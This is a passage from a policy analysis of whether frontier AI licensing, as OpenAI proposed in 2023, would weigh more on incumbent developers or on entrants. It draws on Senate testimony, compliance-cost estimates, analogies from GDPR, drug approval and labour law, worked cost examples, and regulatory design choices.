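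Revenue also lags behind capability. Press reports in 2023 put OpenAI's 2022 revenue at about $28 million. If Congress had adopted a 10²⁵ compute line in 2023 together with California's revenue test, OpenAI would have been the only developer above the compute line, but its revenue would have been far too low to meet the test. The company with the most capable model in the world would have escaped the heaviest duties until at least 2024, unless regulators had treated Microsoft as its affiliate.

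## Whether the burden would have fallen more on incumbents or on entrants

Incumbents already at the frontier would have needed the first licenses under OpenAI's proposal, but entrants could still have carried the heavier burden. An incumbent might have had plenty of money, while a later applicant might have spent a much larger share of its budget on getting a license. A company deterred by the rules from ever training a frontier model would have spent nothing on a license but lost the chance to compete. Licensing could therefore have protected OpenAI from rivals even if it cost OpenAI more dollars than anyone else.

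### What Altman told Welch and Booker

Senator Welch, who wanted a new agency, asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman said an agency might slow American companies so much that China or another country moved ahead. It might also impose costs that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't", and he said regulation had clearly done this before. He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

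Marcus agreed and also warned of regulatory capture. He imagined rules that do little for safety, much like greenwashing, but require so much of companies that "only the big players can do it". Senator Hawley also worried about captured agencies. The agency Marcus described could be strict and still serve the incumbents, whereas people usually picture a captured agency as lenient.

Senator Booker asked about corporate concentration and pointed out that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic. Altman expected many people to develop models but only "a relatively small number of providers" to reach the leading edge. He saw a benefit in the government having fewer companies to watch closely, but also a danger, because consumers still needed a choice and the field needed different ideas. He was confident there would be enough companies, because the technology was so valuable. Marcus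 was more worried, and spoke of technocracy combined with oligarchy. Near the end of the hearing, Senator Blumenthal said it had not covered monopolization, and that rules could "enable the big guys to get bigger".

Altman's two answers are consistent only if new companies work below the frontier. Startups could then compete using last year's models while a handful of supervised firms built the next ones. He did not explain how a startup would become one of those firms. In its June filing, OpenAI asked the government to write any rules for highly capable models so that all developers could "fairly compete and innovate", but it didn't say how the rules would achieve this.

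### Four kinds of developer

The burden would fall first on developers at the frontier. They have revenue or rich backers, so a license requirement would be unlikely to drive them out, although a strict one might make them postpone their next models. Applying first would also give them an advantage, because the agency would learn from them what a good application looks like, and later applicants might have to meet standards built around the incumbents' methods.

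Challengers close to the licensing threshold differed widely in funding. In June 2023, the month of OpenAI's filing, Inflection raised $1.3 billion and Mistral raised €105 million. A license that cost $10 million would have taken less than 1 percent of the money Inflection raised and about 9 percent of Mistral's. The challengers that a license could plausibly have kept out were companies like Mistral.

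An open-weight developer above the licensing threshold would face the same tests as other developers, plus conditions it might be unable to meet once anyone could download the model. It may also earn nothing directly from a model it gives away, so it could not pass the cost of compliance on to customers. Meta could absorb that cost, but a startup might not be able to. For many of these developers, the license would discourage them from releasing the weights more than from training the model.

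Firms well below the licensing threshold would pay for licensing only through their suppliers' prices. If OpenAI spent $10 million on a license for a model that cost $1 billion, and passed all of it on, prices would rise only slightly for a customer such as the maker of a tutoring program. The larger danger for that customer is having fewer suppliers. It would also lose a free alternative if open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models.

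| Developer | When it pays | Cost relative to budget | What a license might deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | First | Low | Rapid release of the next model |
| Funded challenger near the line | On reaching the line | Highest, especially with a delay | Training a frontier model |
| Open-weight developer above the line | On reaching the line | Depends on its backers | Publishing the weights |
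| Well below the line | Only through suppliers' prices | Very low | Growing into a frontier developer |

### Why incumbents might bear more

A licensing agency that opened in 2023 would have spent its first months dealing with OpenAI and perhaps Google, and those companies would have suffered from the agency's mistakes as well as their own.

OpenAI's relative test could have kept the burden on the leading company, since a company that only matched an approved model might not have needed a license. For example, OpenAI would have needed one to train GPT-5, but once the agency had accepted GPT-5 as safe, Anthropic could have caught up without one.

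There is some evidence that this happens in other industries. In a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices in the United States, the economist Ariel Stern compared the first company to enter a new product category with the companies that followed. The first entrants waited 34 percent longer for approval, a difference of about seven months. She estimated that such a delay added at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a device to market.

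But Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which she thought was consistent with the delay being harder on companies with less money. If the same were true of AI, a challenger could easily catch up with the leader under the relative test, but overtaking it would be expensive. Unlike Stern's study of devices, earlier research on drugs had found that early entrants had an advantage in the approval process. The device study therefore shows that a pioneer can bear the larger burden, but it doesn't establish that an AI pioneer would.

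The relative test would also help a follower only if the follower could rely on the leader's safety evidence. Since 1984, makers of generic drugs in the United States have been able to rely on the original drug's trials if they show that their product is equivalent, although they may have to wait for the first company's exclusive rights to expire. But two AI models with equal test scores are much less alike than two pills with the same active ingredient, so an agency might reasonably ask the follower for its own evidence. The follower would then lose most of its advantage.

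### Why entrants might bear more

Part of the cost of compliance is the same for every company. Someone has to read the rules, write the documentation and deal with the regulator whether the model cost $100 million or $1 billion. Some duties also require staff to be available at all times. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer of an advanced model must report within two days any event that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days any cybersecurity breach, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

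A delay makes the difference larger. An incumbent waiting for approval can keep selling its existing model, which would not have needed a license under OpenAI's proposal, while a challenger may have nothing to sell. American air pollution law similarly set stricter standards for new power plants than for old ones, which gave owners a reason to keep the old ones running. The advantage would probably be smaller in AI, because models age much faster than power plants, but a year of sales without a new competitor could still be worth a lot.

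A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, which would mean many companies applying for the first time. The agency would have far more work than when OpenAI applied, so these companies would face a longer queue.

A fixed capability threshold could be harsher still. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $460,000 in three years, assuming that compute is the only cost. License costs would not automatically fall too, and a $10 million license would then cost more than 20 times as much as the training. The savings on training may be smaller for developers with little compute.

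Requiring computing providers to hold licenses would affect AI companies that rent chips more than those that own them. Google trains on its own chips in its own data centers, and xAI built its own cluster in Memphis. A typical startup rents from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which also develop or finance AI models. If those companies had to check a customer's license before a large training run, a startup might have to reveal its plans to a competitor. The provider might also turn away a customer whose legal position looked doubtful, to avoid risking its own license.

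### A hypothetical license

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4's training run at $41 million and cites a prediction of about $1 billion for frontier models in 2024. In a hypothetical case with budgets within that range, an incumbent spends $1 billion to train a model, a challenger spends $100 million, and each pays $10 million for the testing, documentation and legal work needed for a license. The license costs the incumbent the equivalent of 1 percent of its training budget and the challenger 10 percent.

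Now suppose the agency takes six months to decide after training ends. The incumbent's older products still cover its running costs, but the new model would have added $20 million a month in profit, so the delay costs the incumbent $120 million in forgone profit. The challenger has no product and spends $10 million a month on staff, offices and computing contracts, so it loses $60 million.

| | Incumbent | Challenger |
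|---|---|---|
| Training budget | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Compliance cost | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (10%) |
| Cost of a six-month delay | $120 million (12%) | $60 million (60%) |
| Total | $130 million (13%) | $70 million (70%) |

The incumbent loses almost twice as much money as the challenger, but the challenger's loss is more than five times as large relative to its training budget. If the challenger had raised $180 million, it would have $80 million left after training, enough to operate for eight months while it looked for customers. The compliance cost would reduce that to seven months, and the delay would then reduce it to one.

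Investors would take this into account before training began. If they expected the model to bring in $150 million after normal running costs, they would gain $50 million without a license and $40 million with the compliance cost alone, so they would probably still invest. Adding the delay would turn that gain into an expected loss of $20 million and prevent the company from entering.

Each company's model would also be older by the time the company could sell it. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a competitor could match either model after six months with about 40 percent of the original compute. An incumbent can usually recover by starting its next model, but a challenger that has spent most of its money on one training run may not be able to afford another.

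The voluntary review that Axios described in September 2026 gives officials up to 30 days. A one-month review would cut the challenger's total cost from $70 million to $20 million, and the incumbent's from $130 million to $30 million. The challenger would still pay far more relative to its budget, but the investors in this example would now expect a gain of $30 million.

### What compliance costs in Europe and California

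The closest estimate for large general-purpose models is from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that favored binding rules. The analysis used public data and expert interviews to estimate the cost of meeting a strict European Parliament draft of the AI Act. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

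| Training compute | Investment in the model | Estimated compliance cost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | €457 million | about €1 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The compliance cost is a small share of investment at every model size, but the share is about 19 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. Investment rises 33-fold between the two, while the compliance cost less than doubles. Documentation and quality management cost €360,000 at every size.

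The estimate probably understates the burden on a lean startup. The Future Society assumed labor costs of €41 million a year for every model, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. That is about two-thirds of the investment in the smallest model. The estimate also includes buying chips and other hardware, which many startups rent. A small team that rents chips would have a much lower budget, so the same €820,000 would be a larger share of it.

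Higher percentages often appear in debates about the AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and an extra 17 percent on development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both. The 17 percent figure comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission. Its researchers later explained that this was an upper limit for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, at companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The figure is therefore of little use for estimating a frontier developer's costs. In 2024, Germany's statistical office produced a similar estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system.

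These figures show how much worse the rules IBM preferred could be for small companies. Those rules cover particular uses of AI, so they would apply to a startup that makes hiring software, which might have a total budget of a few million dollars. A frontier license would not affect the startup directly.

The final European rules may cost frontier developers more than The Future Society expected. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that the safety chapter of the EU's code goes "far beyond current industry practices". The code contains no cost estimate, only a statement that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". Still, the €1.4 million estimate would have to be far too low for the cost to be a serious obstacle to a company that trains at 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI Act doesn't require a license, so none of these estimates includes the cost of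 waiting for one.

Comparable estimates for California's bills are hard to find, but SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have limited the relative burden by setting a minimum training cost. It covered new models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP only if the training cost more than $100 million. The bill would have required yearly independent audits, but even if compliance had cost $10 million, that would have been less than 10 percent of such a model's training cost. SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so its relative burden could rise as computing becomes cheaper, though it mostly requires developers to publish documents.

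### Privacy rules, size thresholds and drug approval

The European Union's privacy law, GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and let economists study how new rules affect competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and traffic measurement. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of companies' market shares, rose by 17 percent. On this measure, four equal firms score 0.25 and a monopoly scores 1.

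The overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. A second study, by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half.

GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, so these results are a better guide to a broad AI law than to one that covers only frontier models. They partly support Altman's wish to exempt small developers. But an exemption might not fully protect those developers. The websites dropped small suppliers without being ordered to, and a cautious bank might likewise prefer a licensed AI developer, even for a task that required no license.

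Under a frontier-only rule, companies may also change their plans to stay below the threshold. In France, many labor rules apply once a company has 50 employees, and an unusually large number of companies have 49. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) estimated that the rules had the same effect on companies above the threshold as a 2.3 percent tax on wages. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and Van Reenen later found that when demand for their products grew, companies just below the threshold increased their patenting much less than others did. The economists estimated that the rules reduced total innovation by about 5 percent, and that most of the loss was in small improvements, not major inventions.

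Developers choose the size of a training run in advance, so they could stay just under a compute threshold even more easily than a French company can stop at 49 employees. Incumbents might do this too, but the threshold would matter most to a challenger for whom a license was a large expense. Outsiders would struggle to detect it. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of about two on average, so a run at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under a 10²⁶ threshold, could look the same as one at 1.8 × 10²⁶. Anthropic has many models below 10²⁶, but it has asked for a lower threshold, so they are not evidence of avoidance.

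Drug approval looks like the nearest match to a license, because a company can't sell a new drug until the government approves it. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was about $1.1 billion for a sample approved between 2009 and 2018. That figure includes research and failed candidates as well as trials, so it greatly overstates the cost of the approval process. Carpenter (2024) doubts that the FDA's system suits frontier AI, because the product is hard to define and its harms are so uncertain. Delay may be worse in AI than in medicine. A drug patent lasts 20 years, while GPT-4 was in public use for about two, so a six-month review would have taken a quarter as long as the model's commercial life.

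Research on drug approval also bears on Marcus's fear of capture. *Protection without Capture* (2004), by the same political scientist, used a mathematical model to show that an approval agency can favor established companies without being under their influence, because it knows them better and can judge their new applications faster. An AI agency that had already reviewed several OpenAI models might favor OpenAI for the same reason, even if its staff were honest and independent.

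### Critics and defenders of frontier-only licenses

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made one of the strongest arguments that licenses protect incumbents. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the *Frontier AI Regulation* paper, he objected that a new company would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing one, and that the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. He also thought the incumbents' advantage would grow over time, because a company with full access to a powerful model can study its internal workings, train it further and use it to build the next one, while everyone else can use only a restricted service.

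OpenAI's relative test answers part of this objection, because a company that only wanted to match an approved model might not need permission. Even without licensing, incumbents would keep their best models to themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A license to develop models could also slow the compounding that worried Howard by restricting what a company does with a model before release. But his argument still applies to any company that wants to take the lead, which is the kind of entrant incumbents have most reason to fear.

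Howard wanted governments to regulate how AI is used instead, and to require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure. That would leave development open to everyone, but it would shift the burden to the companies that apply AI, many of which are small. It would also do little to prevent harm from a dangerous model that anyone can download.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing would leave a few large companies in control of the legal market while malicious developers ignored the rules. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, had cost less than $1 million to train, though its 384 chips running for 60 days (about 553,000 chip-hours) would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the rental prices they cited.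 They expected that as costs fell, too many people would be able to build a given model for any agency to police. If a few companies controlled the market, thousands of products might depend on the same model and share its security flaws, and a job applicant could be rejected everywhere because every employer used the same system.

A license could stifle competition and still fail to stop criminals, because a startup with investors and customers has to obey the law and a criminal would ignore it. The argument is weaker for the most expensive models. In 2023 nobody could train a better model than GPT-4 for $1 million, and Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that a license limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible. They thought it would gain a few years at most. Whether that is worth the loss of competition depends on how dangerous the models are and how well society uses the time.

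Defenders reply that a high compute threshold automatically protects small developers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that training a model at 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million. It proposes also covering developers who modify an existing model using more than 15 percent of the compute that went into training it. For a model of that size, the modification would cost over $15 million. Individuals and research centers rarely have that much money. On this view, the main barrier to entry is the cost of computing, and a license adds little to it.

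That argument is convincing for paperwork but much less convincing for delays, since a company that can raise $100 million for training may have little money left when it finishes. Defenders have a better argument for accepting some loss of competition. If a model could help someone cause a pandemic, the public shouldn't want a startup in the market that can compete only by skipping the tests. But this justifies only the cost of tests that reduce the danger, not months in a queue or standards that suit the companies that helped write them.

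Anderljung and colleagues conceded much of the critics' point, writing that regulation can increase the power of incumbents even if the regulator has enough expertise, and that the people designing it should actively work against this. They suggested subsidies and other support to help smaller organizations with compliance costs. To prevent capture, they recommended involving many interest groups in writing the rules, rotating officials between jobs, and making former regulators wait before working for companies they supervised. OpenAI's two June documents contain none of these measures.

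Other critics thought the proposal required too little of developers below the licensing threshold. Brookings argued that licensing was not enough to oversee large language models, especially if it applied only to efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities". Suspicion of incumbents persisted in September 2026, when Axios reported criticism that OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for some regulation could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up.

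### Design choices that decide the answer

OpenAI left most of the details open, so its proposal could have become a law that mainly burdened OpenAI or one that mainly protected it.

| Design choice | Puts more of the burden on incumbents | Puts more of the burden on entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Moves up with the frontier | Stays fixed while more developers cross it |
| Existing models | Need a license if they are above the line | Stay on sale without one |
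| Time to decide | Short, with a binding deadline | Open-ended |
| Cost of tests | Rises with revenue, or the public pays | Same for every applicant |
| Safety evidence | Followers can rely on the leader's | Every applicant starts again |
| Standards | Public, and written with small developers | Unclear, or based on incumbents' methods |
| Computing providers | Report to the agency in confidence | Judge their own competitors |

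Two of the choices that help entrants could also let dangerous models escape the rules: raising the licensing threshold as the most advanced models improve, and letting entrants rely on the leading company's evidence. To protect both safety and competition, a government would do better to keep those models under the rules and make licenses quicker and cheaper for companies with little money.

In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a bill that would have required licenses only from dominant technology platforms, defined partly by their number of users and their sales. This would have put the whole burden on incumbents, but a rule based on size can miss a company such as OpenAI, which was little known to the public until it released ChatGPT.

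Clear standards are among the few changes that would help entrants without exempting anyone. Stern found that approval times for medical devices fell meaningfully after the regulator published objective guidelines. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that developers will have to automate much of their compliance work, because human experts can't keep up with large systems that change constantly. A public agency could reduce the fixed costs that are hardest on small companies by providing the software for this, but incumbents' advantage would grow if they built it for themselves.

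A deadline would probably matter even more. The rules could give the agency 30 days to decide on a complete application and require it to give reasons for any extension. Automatic approval after 30 days would protect challengers best, but it would also let a dangerous model through whenever the agency fell behind. The government could instead pay part of a small applicant's running costs during an extension. In the hypothetical case, five extra months would cost the challenger $50 million, so covering even half would be a large subsidy. Having to pay it would also give the government a reason to hire enough reviewers.
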